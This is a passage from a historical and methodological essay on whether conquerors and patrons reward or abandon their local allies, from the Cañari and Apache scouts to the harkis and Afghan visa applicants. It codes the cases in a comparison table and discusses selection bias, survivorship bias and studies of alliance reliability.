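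Having the promise in a statute helped the Afghans because a visa process already existed when the troops left and lawyers could go to court to enforce it. In February 2026, a federal court ruled that the government could not pause decisions on existing applications indefinitely, but it did not require the government to issue visas or let anyone in. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had heard that nearly 15,000 members of the class action had waited an average of 663 days at the approval stage, partly because the State Department had cut the unit's staff. The government was also asking to end the group's status as a class. *DC Circ. Mulls Whether Gov't Can Drag Feet On Afghan Visas* (Dreid, 2026) reports that appeals court judges sounded unconvinced at a hearing in November.

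### Reputation at home

Concern for reputation among future allies can hardly explain the latest payments. France was not recruiting Algerian auxiliaries in 2022, and the United States did not need Hmong soldiers in 2018. The United States also still found partners after abandoning earlier ones. Afghans worked for it after the fall of Long Tieng, and Syrian Kurds fought beside it even though it had dropped the Iraqi Kurds in 1975. These partners had enemies of their own and few other possible sponsors.

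A government also has a reputation among its own citizens, some of whom may be ashamed of what it did. AfghanEvac's *The Unfinished Mission* (2026) argues that the United States eventually honored its commitments to its allies after Vietnam only because veterans and other Americans pressed for years. AfghanEvac is an advocacy group with an interest in believing that pressure works, and the United States had other reasons to admit refugees from communist governments during the Cold War. But the Hmong case and the harkis' long campaign in France broadly fit the claim.

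A late apology may still be poor evidence that a government has come to care more about keeping its word. Suppose H is 20, R is zero, and rescuing 100,000 people would cost 100, so the patron leaves them. Sixty years later, 10,000 survivors and children ask for compensation that would cost 5 in total. The patron pays, although H has not changed. In France, the fears of 1962 about the OAS and a new war had also disappeared long before the compensation law. The same patron could apologize sincerely for abandoning one group of allies and then abandon the next, because that group would again be large and expensive to move.

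Hmong resettlement and the Afghan visas are better evidence that domestic opinion can matter, because they cost much more than a speech or a memorial and came within years of the withdrawal. Yet public support is weaker for admitting people. In a poll AfghanEvac published in August 2026, 84 percent of likely voters wanted to keep the promise to Afghan allies, while support for admitting them started at 52 percent.

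People who oppose abandoning former allies can still prevent some of the harm. On 3 November 2026, a federal judge barred the government from sending any Afghans to Afghanistan or Pakistan that week. The Straits Times' *US federal court blocks Afghan deportation plan* (2026) reports that American media had expected the government to deport more than 150 people, including relatives of former allies, though officials told the court they had no flights planned. In June, 83 members of the House of Representatives, led by a Democrat and a Republican who were both combat veterans, had written to the secretary of state about the Afghans in Qatar, according to AfghanEvac (2026). By mid-November, 1,033 people were still in the camp there, and the United States had admitted five since October 2025.

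## The cases side by side

France abandoned most of the harkis, while Spain let Tlaxcala keep its council and many of its privileges for centuries. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show why the allies were treated differently. A better comparison uses what political scientists call a *most-similar pair*, two allies that were alike in most ways but fared differently. If both served the same victor in the same years, neither the victor's character nor the customs of the time can explain why only one did well. Any two groups still differ in several ways, so a pair is more useful for ruling out causes than for proving one.

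### Two communities of Cañari

The Cañari came from the highlands of what is now southern Ecuador. After conquering them in the fifteenth century, the Incas moved many of them to other parts of the empire, including the capital, Cuzco, where they served as guards and soldiers. When two Inca brothers later fought for the throne, most Cañari backed the loser, Huáscar. The winner, Atahualpa, had so many of them killed that a Spanish chronicler reported fifteen women for every man in 1547. The Cañari in both Cuzco and their homeland therefore had reason to welcome Atahualpa's enemies.

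*Contribución a la Etnohistoria Ecuatoriana* (Moreno Yánez and Oberem, 1981) covers the Cañari who stayed in their homeland. Their chiefs met Francisco Pizarro on the coast in 1532 and asked for help against Atahualpa's officials. Cañari guides and warriors then helped the Spaniards take Quito, and several hundred more marched to relieve Lima when an Inca army besieged it in 1536. In 1540 a conquistador took the Cañari's food and rounded up 800 of them as porters. The chiefs complained to Quito's town council, which sided with them, called their province the key to the country and warned that they might flee or rebel.

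By 1554 the Spaniards were treating these Cañari like any other Indigenous group. That year they still recruited the Cañari to put down a revolt in the north, but placed them under an Inca noble, with a son of Atahualpa commanding all the Indigenous troops. They also forced the Cañari into new settlements and raised their taxes and labour duties. When some Cañari chiefs joined a planned uprising in 1578, the colonial government sent the same son of Atahualpa to confiscate their weapons and bring chiefs to Quito as prisoners.

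The Cañari of Cuzco did much better. As Schoepflin (2024) describes in *De los famossos hechos de los yndios cañares y de sus privilegios*, they worked for the Spaniards as soldiers, messengers, prison guards and executioners. In 1572 Viceroy Francisco de Toledo imposed tribute on Andeans who had not paid it before, including descendants of the Incas, but he confirmed the exemptions of the Cañari and the Chachapoya in return for continued service. The Cañari leader Francisco Chilche killed an Inca champion in single combat during the siege of Cuzco in 1536 and re-enacted the killing at a religious festival in 1555. The display offended the Inca nobles, and Arana Bustamante (2009), in *Un incidente en la vida de Francisco Chilche*, interprets it as a reminder to the Spaniards.

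Both communities joined the Spaniards early and fought for them repeatedly, so neither early support nor good service explains the difference. By the 1550s, their positions were very different. The Spaniards in Cuzco lived among Inca nobles, and an independent Inca court held out in the mountains at Vilcabamba until 1572, so a guard with no sympathy for the Incas would have been hard to replace. Around the Cañari homeland, the Spaniards mainly wanted tribute and labour, which any village could supply.

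The Spaniards in Cuzco thus had both a rival nearby and a use for allies who were hard to replace, and we can't tell from these two cases which mattered more. The Cañari of Cuzco were still prominent in the city's public ceremonies in 1610, long after Vilcabamba fell, which suggests that their work as guards mattered even without the Inca threat. The price of the reward probably mattered too, since exempting one community in Cuzco would have cost the Crown less than exempting a whole province.

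### Two groups of Apache scouts

The United States Army hired Apaches to track other Apaches in Arizona. In 1881, soldiers arrested a medicine man at Cibecue Creek, and most of the 23 Western Apache scouts with them mutinied. The army hanged three of the mutineers but kept recruiting Western Apache scouts, the last of whom retired in 1947. The Western Apache also kept reservations in their own country.

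The Chiricahua Apache also supplied scouts, including many who served against Geronimo, a Chiricahua war leader, in 1885–86. Two of them, Kayitah and Martine, walked into his camp and helped persuade him to surrender in September 1886. The army then sent both men to Florida as prisoners with Geronimo's band. It also deported nearly 400 Chiricahua who had stayed peacefully on the reservation. Chato, a former scout, went to Washington with an official delegation that summer and received a medal, but the army stopped him on the way home and sent him to Florida too. According to a report from the time, 65 of the 82 men at Fort Marion, one of the prisons, were former scouts. The government held the Chiricahua as prisoners of war until 1913–14 and never gave them back a reservation in Arizona.

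Loyalty does not explain this difference. Western Apache scouts had mutinied, yet their people stayed in Arizona, while the Chiricahua scouts who helped end the war went to prison.

Usefulness partly explains the difference in treatment. After Geronimo's surrender, few Chiricahua remained at large for the Chiricahua scouts to track, while the army was still using Western Apache scouts against small groups in 1890. But the army could have simply discharged the scouts it no longer needed. It imprisoned the Chiricahua scouts instead, probably because officials saw them as part of a people they feared, and because settlers in Arizona wanted every Chiricahua gone. In the study by Bolte and colleagues, militias that differed ethnically from the new rulers were more likely to be disbanded. Both groups of scouts were equally foreign to the army, so kinship with the enemy may be a separate risk for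 collaborators.

### The Huanca, the Cherokee and the Mfengu

The Huanca lived in the Jauja valley, on the road between Lima and Cuzco. The Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza argued in the 1970s that they allied with Pizarro to escape Inca rule and stayed loyal to Spain. He took the festivities Spaniards saw in the valley in 1533 as a welcome for the new allies. Perales Munguía (2016), in *Periplos europeos tempranos y fiestas andinas*, thinks the festivities were Andean ceremonies that had little to do with the visitors. He also notes that Espinoza relied on petitions to the Crown for rewards, in which Huanca chiefs had reason to play up their past help.

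The Huanca later helped the Crown defeat a revolt by Spanish settlers, as Flores Núñez (2020) describes in *La participación indígena durante la revuelta de Francisco Hernández Girón (1553-1554)*. Two of the valley's three districts supplied 883 spies, porters and fighters to accompany about 50 Spanish soldiers. A chief's son led one contingent, partly because people might otherwise have run away, so the chiefs may have been much keener on the alliance than their followers. Philip II granted the Huanca a coat of arms, but ordinary people went on paying tribute. The chiefs were exempt, but according to *The Incas under Spanish Colonial Institutions*, Spanish law generally exempted hereditary chiefs, so their exemption should not be counted as a reward.

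About 500 Cherokee fought beside Andrew Jackson at Horseshoe Bend in March 1814. Some swam the river behind the Red Sticks, the Creek faction they were fighting, took the faction's canoes and helped attack it from the rear. The treaty Jackson imposed on the Creek that August also took land the Cherokee claimed. In March 1816 the American government recognized the Cherokee claim and agreed to pay for damage its troops had done to Cherokee property. By September Jackson had persuaded Cherokee leaders to sell most of the disputed land. As president, he signed the Indian Removal Act of 1830. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to go west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

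Junaluska, a veteran of the battle, reportedly saved Jackson's life there. He had to go west with the others but later walked back to North Carolina, which gave him citizenship and land.

The Mfengu of southern Africa fared much better at first. Many were refugees from wars further north-east, living as dependants of the Xhosa. In 1835, during a war with the Xhosa, the British brought about 16,000 of them into the Cape Colony and settled them along the frontier. Mfengu men fought for the British in three more wars against the Xhosa, the last ending in 1878. From the 1860s, many received land that the British had taken from the Xhosa, and some became prosperous farmers. After the last war, the Mfengu kept their land, but the Cape government disarmed them along with its other African subjects. Some historians reject the refugee story and argue that many of the people moved in 1835 were Xhosa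 captives or labourers.

The British could reward the Mfengu with Xhosa land. The United States could go on rewarding the Cherokee only by leaving them on land that its own settlers wanted, which meant giving up more as cotton farming spread and prospectors found gold there.

### The coded table

The table below gives each case a starting year, usually when the victor won or the patron left. Five questions describe the position at that point:

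- **Armed:** did the ally have independent armed strength?
- **Useful:** did the victor have further work for the ally, beyond the war it had just won?
- **Rivals:** did the victor still face a dangerous enemy?
- **Replaceable:** could others do the ally's work? If the victor had no work for the ally, the answer is yes.
- **Reputation:** could the reaction of other partners, a court or a higher authority make a breach costly?

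The last two columns give the outcome after ten years and after two generations (about fifty to sixty years). "Mixed" means the ally received an important part of its reward but lost or never got another, or leaders and followers fared differently. Every entry is a judgement made with hindsight, and a question mark shows where a historian could reasonably disagree.

| Ally and victor or patron, starting year | Armed | Useful | Rivals | Replaceable | Reputation | Ten years | Two generations |
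|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian allies, Rome, 90 BCE | Y | Y | Y | N | Y? | Rewarded | Rewarded? |
| Tlaxcala, Spain, 1521 | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | Rewarded | Rewarded? |
| Huejotzingo, Spain, 1521 | Y | Y? | Y | Y? | Y? | Discarded? | Discarded? |
| Encomenderos, Spain, 1521 | Y | Y | Y? | N | Y? | Rewarded | Mixed |
| Ciudad Vieja's founders, Spain, 1528 | Y? | Y | Y | N? | Y | Mixed | Mixed? |
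| Huanca, Spain, 1533 | Y? | Y | Y | N? | Y? | Mixed? | Mixed? |
| Cañari of the homeland, Spain, 1534 | Y | Y | Y | N? | Y? | Mixed? | Discarded |
| Cañari of Cuzco, Spain, 1534 | Y? | Y | Y | N | Y? | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Wu Sangui, Qing, 1644 | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | Rewarded | Discarded |
| Mir Jafar, East India Company, 1757 | N? | Y | Y | Y | N? | Mixed | Mixed? |
| Omichund, East India Company, 1757 | N | N | Y | Y | N | Discarded | Discarded |
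| Native nations, Britain, 1783 | Y | Y? | Y | N | Y? | Mixed | Discarded? |
| Creek allies, United States, 1814 | Y | N? | Y | Y? | N? | Discarded | Discarded |
| Cherokee, United States, 1814 | Y | N? | Y | Y? | N? | Mixed | Discarded |
| Native nations, Britain, 1814 | N? | N | N | Y | N? | Discarded | Discarded |
| Mfengu, Britain, 1835 | Y? | Y | Y | N | Y? | Rewarded | Rewarded? |
| Indian princes, Britain, 1858 | N | Y | N? | N | Y | Rewarded | Rewarded |
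| Chiricahua scouts, United States, 1886 | N | N | N | Y | N | Discarded | Discarded |
| Western Apache scouts, United States, 1886 | N | Y? | N | Y | N | Rewarded? | Rewarded? |
| Left SRs, Bolsheviks, 1917 | Y? | Y | Y | N? | N? | Discarded? | Discarded? |
| Makhno, Bolsheviks, 1920 | Y | N | N? | Y | N | Discarded | Discarded |
| Gurkhas, Britain, 1947 | N | Y | Y | Y? | Y? | Rewarded | Rewarded |
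| Indian princes, India, 1950 | N | N | N? | Y | Y | Rewarded | Discarded |
| Harkis, France, 1962 | N | N | N | Y | N | Discarded | Discarded? |
| Iraqi Kurds, Iran, 1975 | N? | N? | N? | Y | N | Discarded | Mixed? |
| Hmong, United States, 1975 | N | N | N | Y | N? | Mixed | Mixed |
| Militias, Georgia and Tajikistan, 1992 | Y | Y | Y | Y? | N? | Mixed | Too early |
| SDF, United States, 2019 | Y? | Y | Y | N | Y? | Too early | Too early |
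| Afghan employees, United States, 2021 | N | N | N | Y | Y? | Too early | Too early |

The table leaves out Texcoco and the Purépecha, whose terms are too poorly known, and Venice, which helped France to conquer a neighbour.

The starting date can change how a case is classified. The Italians count as rewarded because the ten years are counted from 90 BCE, when Rome offered citizenship. If they were counted from 125 BCE, when an earlier proposal failed, the Italians would have had no reward by the end. The Iraqi Kurds' second outcome is also debatable because they now have an autonomous region, though it resulted more from later wars than from Iran.

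### What a truth table can show

*Qualitative comparative analysis*, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s, groups cases by their combination of conditions. Each combination gets a row in a *truth table*. If every case in a row had the same outcome, that combination may be enough to produce it. If the outcomes differ, a condition is missing or the coding is wrong. An empty row is a combination that nobody has observed.

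Two rows with the same outcome can sometimes be merged. The Indian princes under Britain and the Western Apache scouts were useful, unarmed in the sense used here, and served a victor without dangerous rivals. Both groups kept their rewards, although only the princes were hard to replace. Replaceability can therefore be removed from the comparison, which leaves the simpler rule that a secure victor rewards useful, unarmed allies. But this rule rests on only two cases, and one of them is doubtful.

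Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows. Four conditions give 16, which fifteen cases could not fill even if no two were alike, and five give 32. Leaving out reputation, the condition that is hardest to code, the 29 cases fall into nine rows:

| Armed | Useful | Rivals | Replaceable | Cases | Outcome after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Y | Y | N | 12 | 6 rewarded, 4 mixed, 1 discarded, 1 too early |
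| Y | Y | Y | Y | 2 | 1 mixed, 1 discarded |
| N | Y | Y | Y | 2 | 1 rewarded, 1 mixed |
| N | Y | N | N | 1 | 1 rewarded |
| N | Y | N | Y | 1 | 1 rewarded |
| Y | N | Y | Y | 2 | 1 mixed, 1 discarded |
| Y | N | N | Y | 1 | 1 discarded |
| N | N | Y | Y | 1 | 1 discarded |
| N | N | N | Y | 7 | 1 rewarded, 1 mixed, 4 discarded, 1 too early |

Seven rows are empty. Four of them must be, because an ally with no work to do counts as replaceable. Two of the other three are for armed, useful allies of a victor without rivals. Such cases could best show whether arms still protect an ally once the victor is secure. Wu Sangui could fill one of these two rows if his case were dated from 1662, after the last serious Ming claimant died, but it is doubtful that the Qing still needed him much by then.

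Two rows contain nineteen of the cases. The largest row includes both Cañari communities, whose fortunes diverged only later, so they cannot be distinguished by their starting conditions.

### Which conditions separate the outcomes

Counting one condition at a time is cruder, but it uses every case with a known outcome. The next table shows how many allies were rewarded with and without each condition.

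| Condition at the start | Ten years: with | Ten years: without | Two generations: with | Two generations: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation at stake | 9 of 14 | 1 of 13 | 6 of 14 | 1 of 12 |
| Useful | 9 of 17 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Hard to replace | 7 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 14 |
| Victor facing rivals | 7 of 18 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 17 | 2 of 9 |
| Armed | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 15 | 3 of 11 |

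These figures describe only the cases chosen here and are not estimates of how often victors reward their allies.

After ten years, reputation best separates the rewarded collaborators from the discarded ones, and usefulness comes second. After two generations, usefulness comes first and reputation second, mainly because India stopped paying its princes. I trust the result for usefulness more at both dates. A historian could dispute 18 of the 29 codings for reputation, since nearly every victor has some audience, but only six of those for usefulness. If the Creek and the Cherokee also counted as useful in 1814, useful allies would still do better after ten years, with nine of 19 rewarded, compared with one of eight allies who were not useful.

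Usefulness and reputation also have the same coding in 23 cases, so the table provides little evidence about either alone. This overlap is expected because a victor still recruiting allies has work for them and a reason to look trustworthy. India's princes are the only clear case of allies protected by courts and promises after their usefulness had ended.

Rivals make little difference by themselves. Most victors with rivals also had work for their allies, and most victors without rivals did not. Only one of the two conditions held in five cases, and in those the allies kept a reward only if they were still useful. The Company still had rivals in 1757 and the United States was still fighting Britain in 1814, but neither had much further use for Omichund, the Creek or the Cherokee, and none of them kept a reward. The Indian princes and the Western Apache scouts were useful to victors without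 dangerous rivals, and both kept rewards. Three of the codings are doubtful, but the result suggests that rivals protect an ally mainly by giving the victor work for the ally to do.

Armed strength is the only condition whose effect on being discarded reverses over time. After ten years, victors had discarded four of 16 armed allies and five of 11 unarmed ones. After two generations, they had discarded eight of 15 armed allies and still five of 11 unarmed ones. The four additions are Wu Sangui, the Cañari of the homeland, the Cherokee and Britain's Native allies of 1783. The reversal may reflect victors growing stronger over time, but coding a few cases differently could remove it.

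### Is "kept while needed" circular?

This evidence suggests that victors keep their allies while they need them. But, like Robinson's theory of collaboration, the rule explains nothing if the only evidence that a victor needed an ally is that it kept the ally.

To avoid this, usefulness has to be judged from evidence that predates the victor's decision, such as a payroll, a request for troops or an official's complaint that nobody else could do the job. The Cañari of Cuzco pass this test because they were already working as guards and soldiers before Toledo confirmed their exemption. The Iraqi Kurds fail it because the Algiers agreement ended both their usefulness to Iran and Iran's support for them. Coding them as useless would use the outcome to define the cause, while coding them by their usefulness the day before the agreement would make them an exception to the rule.

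The rule can fail when usefulness is coded in advance. The Bolsheviks needed the Left SRs' peasant support, although the Left SRs struck first. The Cañari of the homeland are a harder case for the rule. In 1540 the Quito council recorded how much it depended on them, and in 1554 officials still wanted them as soldiers, but by then the Spaniards, who could compel their service, had taken away their privileges.

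A better explanation seems to be that victors keep rewarding an ally as long as they need something the ally can refuse to give. Gurkha recruits were volunteers, and the Tlaxcalans settled their terms before anyone moved north in 1591. The porters from Jauja had much less choice. This explanation is harder to test because it requires evidence of both whether the victor wanted the ally's help and whether the ally could have refused.

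Another difficulty is that some of these rewards resemble wages. Toledo exempted the Cañari of Cuzco in return for continued service, so the exemption would have been at risk if the service stopped. "Kept while needed" explains little about arrangements like this, because the reward depended on the service from the start. A reward promised for past help, however, should outlast the work. Tlaxcala still had its separate status in 1793, and the princes kept their purses for about twenty years.

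In a fairer test, one group of historians would rate each collaborator's usefulness using only documents written before the decision to reward or discard them. A second group would classify the outcomes without seeing those ratings. Nobody appears to have done this for these cases, so the existing usefulness ratings probably fit the outcomes better than they should.

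## How the choice of cases biases the count

Ten of the 27 coded allies with a known outcome, or 37 percent, had kept their rewards after ten years. This figure may be a poor *base rate*, which is a starting estimate for a new case based on how often something happened in similar past cases (the *reference class*). The 27 allies are not a random sample of everyone who helped a conqueror. Historians had reasons for writing about them, and those reasons may be related to how the allies fared. The resulting error, *selection bias*, would remain even if every entry in the table were correct.

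Nobody seems to have measured this bias for conquerors' allies. But for more than forty years, political scientists have counted how often states keep a related kind of promise, the military alliance. Their estimates range from about a quarter of the time to about three-quarters.

### How often states honour alliances

Alan Ned Sabrosky published one of the first counts in 1980, covering about 150 years of wars. According to The Strategist's *Do alliances work?* (2012), he found that allies fought beside each other 27 percent of the time, stayed out 61 percent and fought on opposite sides 12 percent. Siverson and King, also in 1980, arrived at 23 percent.

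Many of these states had never promised to fight. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) read the treaties for *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* and found that some applied only to a named enemy or region, while others required no more than neutrality or consultation. In Sabrosky's count, a state that promised neutrality and stayed neutral looked unreliable. Leeds and colleagues counted only wars that triggered a treaty's terms, and asked whether each state had done what it promised. By that measure, states kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time before 1945.

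The American commitment to Pakistan shows how much the wording can matter. Both countries belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, but the United States had limited its promise under that treaty to cases of communist aggression. The treaty therefore did not oblige the United States to help Pakistan in its 1971 war with India, although a separate agreement with Pakistan did.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied much the same method to a longer period, from 1816 to 2003. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, reports that they found states honoured 50 percent of their commitments overall and 41 percent of defence pacts. Her figures imply that the rate fell sharply after 1945, from 61 percent (about 36 of the 59 commitments tested by war) to 14 percent (about six of 43).

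Storm doubts that states' reliability fell so much, though it may have fallen. To count as helping, an ally had to send at least 1,000 troops or lose at least 100 in battle. In 1958, when China shelled islands that Taiwan held, American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys but did not join the fighting, so the United States counts as having broken its promise. It also counts as failing twice in 1969, when El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war, because two treaties committed it to defend both. Most of its two-country defence treaties from this period require each side only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", which leaves each side wide discretion over how to respond.

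The most recent estimate of alliance reliability is about two-thirds, for alliances tested by war over two centuries. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, calculated rates both for whole alliances and for individual allies, which can differ greatly. If someone attacks one member of a ten-member alliance and eight of the other nine help, counting by ally gives a rate of 89 percent. Counting by alliance gives a single case, which a strict coder would call a failure and a lenient one a success. They also found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances of several states, but a few closely related cases accounted for the low figure in those alliances.

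These estimates differ because they cover different years and kinds of promise and use different tests of whether a state kept its word. Anyone counting conquerors' promises would face the same choices with worse documents; Cortés, for example, left no written treaty with Tlaxcala.

### Attackers choose which alliances to test

Even if everyone agreed on how to read the treaties, researchers would still see whether a state honours its alliance only when a war breaks out, as Smith (1996) pointed out in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*. Long, in *A Winning Proposition?*, explains Smith's argument that attackers target the alliances they expect to fail, so the wars that follow show more broken promises than a representative sample of alliances would.

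For example, if members would honour 80 firm alliances 90 percent of the time and 20 doubtful ones 30 percent of the time, the true rate across all 100 is 78 percent. If attackers strike 5 percent of the firm alliances and 40 percent of the doubtful ones, they will attack four firm alliances and eight doubtful ones. On average, members will honour six of those 12, so the observed rate is 50 percent.

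The problem may have worsened since 1945. Storm calculates that wars tested 53 percent of defence alliances before then and only 19 percent afterwards, although the number of alliances had grown. NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause just once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the data exclude that case because the attackers were not a state. Nieman and Gibler argue similarly that democracies look like better allies than autocracies partly because they tend to have peaceful neighbours and seldom have to fight for anyone.

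Some unreliable alliances are also never tested in war. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* describes how less reliable alliances attract more disputes, but those disputes are less likely to end in war because the members make concessions. Smith found that states with unreliable allies were more likely to surrender when attacked. Both effects remove unreliable alliances from the sample, which offsets some of the bias.

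Another explanation for broken alliances does not depend on sampling. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states were more likely to break their treaties after a change in their power or in how they made policy, and that major powers were more likely to break theirs, probably because they had less to lose. If such changes are the main cause, many broken alliances were sound when the states signed them. The two explanations are compatible, because an attacker can notice these changes too.

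Researchers can also bias the count by deciding which cases qualify. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, examined a dispute about how often a country's threat to defend another state stops an attack. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of those crises as real cases, and at most two of the ten as successes. They rejected most of the others for lack of evidence that the attacker seriously meant to attack or that the defender seriously meant to defend.

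Fearon argued that removing the less believable threats from the count would by itself lower the success rate. A state that expects firm resistance will usually start a crisis only if it wants the prize badly, so the crises with the most believable threats tend to have the most determined attackers, who are hard to stop. Removing the less believable threats leaves mostly these difficult cases. The lower success rate would not show that believable threats don't work, because such threats may have prevented many crises from starting.

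### Who left a record

Allies who survived had more time and more reason to leave records than those who did not. Tlaxcala had painters, embassies and a council with an archive. Cempoala, near the Gulf coast, gave Cortés his first large group of allies in 1519. Disease killed most of its people within decades, and the colonial authorities later moved the last few families elsewhere. No comparable collection of petitions from Cempoala seems to survive. This *survivorship bias* makes rewards look more common than they were.

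The victor's own records don't fully correct this bias. A government that destroys an ally has reason to call it a traitor, as the Bolsheviks did with Makhno. If that is the only account left, a historian listing collaborators may not realize that the group had collaborated.

Survivors' papers also exaggerate some complaints. People petitioned the Spanish Crown because they wanted something, so they emphasized their services and the promises not yet kept. Allies content with their treatment had less reason to write. Survivorship bias may therefore increase the number of rewarded allies in the record while making each look worse off than it was.

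Fame can have the opposite effect and make betrayal look more common than it was. Most people who know anything about Omichund know that Clive cheated him, and the harkis are famous mainly because France abandoned them. Later writers have much less to say about an ally whose patron kept his promises. Wigod, an English landholder at Wallingford, seems to have helped William the Conqueror's army cross the Thames in 1066. He apparently kept his lands, and his daughter married a Norman baron. Few people except specialists in the period have heard of him, and anyone who collects cases by searching for betrayed allies will find too few like his.

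#### Correcting for missing records

A simple formula shows how far uneven records can shift a rate. Let *r* be the true share of allies who kept their rewards. Let *a* be the chance that such an ally appears in the record, and *b* the chance that a discarded ally does. Out of all allies, a share *ra* are both rewarded and recorded, and a share (1−*r*)*b* are both discarded and recorded. So

**observed reward share = ra / (ra + (1−r)b)**

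Suppose that victors reward 30 percent of their allies. If rewarded allies have an 80 percent chance of leaving a record and discarded allies only 40 percent, the observed share of rewarded allies is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or 46 percent. If discarded allies are more famous and the two chances are reversed, the observed share is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 18 percent. The first figure is about two and a half times the second, although the true share is the same in both cases.

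The bias depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If historians lose nine-tenths of all cases evenly, the observed share stays right on average but becomes less precise. If rewarded allies are twice as likely to appear as unrewarded ones, the observed odds of reward are twice the true odds. Among the 27 coded allies, the observed odds are 10 to 17, with mixed outcomes counted as unrewarded. If rewarded allies were twice as likely to appear, the true odds would be 5 to 17, or a 23 percent share. If they were half as likely, the true odds would be 20 to 17, or 54 percent.

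Nobody knows the ratio for conquerors' allies, but a historian could estimate it for a single campaign with a separate list of participants, such as a payroll or a muster roll. Suppose the list names 20 allied towns, and local tax records show that eight kept their rewards and 12 did not. If the standard histories mention six of the eight but only four of the 12, then *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 0.33. A reader of those histories would think that 60 percent of the towns kept their rewards, when the true share was 40 percent.

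The count will be biased if the list of collaborators depends on whether they were rewarded or discarded. Ciudad Vieja's petition of 1573 would be a poor source for the list because the petitioners left out the Maya who fought beside them. Tax records can also have gaps, especially for towns that no longer existed.

### Promises that nobody had to keep

If a conquest fails, nobody finds out whether the conqueror would have kept its promises. In August 1798, about a thousand French soldiers landed in the west of Ireland, where thousands of Irish rebels joined them. The French surrendered at Ballinamuck the following month. The British treated them as prisoners of war and sent them home, but killed hundreds of the Irish. Nobody knows whether France would have let a victorious Irish republic govern itself.

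Counting only victors leaves out the allies of contenders who lost, which makes helping a conqueror look safer than it was. If a contender has a 50 percent chance of winning and would then reward its allies 40 percent of the time, an ally who joins at the start has only a 20 percent chance of being rewarded after a victory.

The effect of failed conquests on an estimate of victors' honesty is harder to judge. A contender close to defeat may promise far more than it could deliver. If such contenders usually lose, the count omits many of the promises least likely to be kept, and the victors who remain look more honest than contenders in general. But generous and trustworthy contenders can also lose, and there is no obvious way to tell how many of each kind are missing.

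### Allies who chose their victor

Some allies could choose whom to help and avoided contenders they did not trust, which also makes the record look better than it would if allies had chosen at random. Suppose that half of all contenders are fairly honest and reward 60 percent of their allies, while the other half reward only 10 percent. An ally who chose at random would have a 35 percent chance of a reward. If the honest contenders attract three allies for every one who joins a dishonest contender, 47.5 percent of the allies in the record will have been rewarded.

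This bias is probably smaller for conquered peoples than for states. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* found that states with good records were more likely to join later alliances. But even states sometimes accept unreliable partners, as in the alliances Narang and LeVeck studied, and a town facing destruction by a neighbour may have only one possible protector.

Collaborators' care in choosing whom to join can also hide the effect of a victor's character. By reasoning like Fearon's, someone who joins a notorious cheat probably has some protection, such as payment in advance or a hostage, or they would have stayed away. Cheats might then seem to have paid almost as often as honest victors, and a historian comparing the two groups could conclude that character hardly mattered, even though the cheats' allies were paid only because they had taken precautions.

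A standard statistical correction for samples like this uses one equation to predict which cases enter the sample and another to predict how they end, and allows for unmeasured causes that affect both. But Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, showed with simulated data that the correction can work badly when the parties anticipate one another's choices. Leaving this anticipation out of the model produced worse errors than ignoring the shared unmeasured causes. The correction did better only when the parties were not acting strategically, or when they knew so little about each other's preferences that strategy hardly mattered.

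For collaborators, a better model would therefore start with the ally's decision to help, including what the ally expected from the victor and what would have happened if it had refused. Historians can sometimes find evidence of this, as with the Aztec offer that Tlaxcala turned down in 1520, but for most allies it is probably lost.

### Cases still running

Historians can count an ally as rewarded when he later lost the reward, because they stopped following his case too soon. If victors reward 100 allies, and each year 2 percent of those who still have their rewards lose them, 82 still have them after ten years and only 36 after fifty. A list of mostly recent conquests would therefore make rewards look much more secure than a list of old ones, even if victors' behavior had not changed.

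A count made soon after a withdrawal can err the other way and miss rewards, because help may arrive late. Someone who judged the Hmong case in the summer of 1975 would have missed the later resettlement of tens of thousands of people in the United States. News coverage makes this worse, since reporters pay most attention to an ally during a crisis. American visas for Afghans almost stopped at the start of 2026, so two people describing the programme a few months apart could reach opposite conclusions.

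One remedy is to judge every case after the same number of years and leave out those that have not yet run that long. This wastes information about the early years of the excluded cases. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, keeps that information. For each year after the victory, the researcher counts how many allies still had their rewards at the start and what share lost them during the year. A case that has run for eight years is included in the first eight calculations and then drops out without counting as either a success or a failure.

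The method assumes that cases that drop out early are otherwise like the rest. This assumption would be doubtful if, for example, the militias that dropped out of a study when war resumed were also the ones their governments trusted least.

### Many cases from one empire

Spain, Britain and the United States account for 21 of the 29 coded allies, seven each, counting the East India Company as British. We can learn less about victors in general from seven allies of Spain than from seven allies of different empires, because Spain's allies dealt with the same Crown under much the same laws and watched one another, as Huejotzingo watched Tlaxcala.

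Survey researchers have a rough rule for such groups. If each victor supplies *m* cases and the correlation between outcomes under the same victor is *ρ*, then

**equivalent number of independent cases = n / (1 + (m−1)ρ)**

where *n* is the total number of cases. With seven allies of one empire and a *ρ* of 0.5, the seven are worth 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75 independent cases. If *ρ* is zero, they are worth seven, and if it is one, they are worth a single case.

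This matters even for a much larger count. Suppose someone found 100 promises and victors had kept 40. If the cases were independent, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. If the promises came from ten victors with ten allies each, and *ρ* was 0.5, the 100 cases would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin would be about 23 points. The 40 percent estimate would then be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 63 percent.

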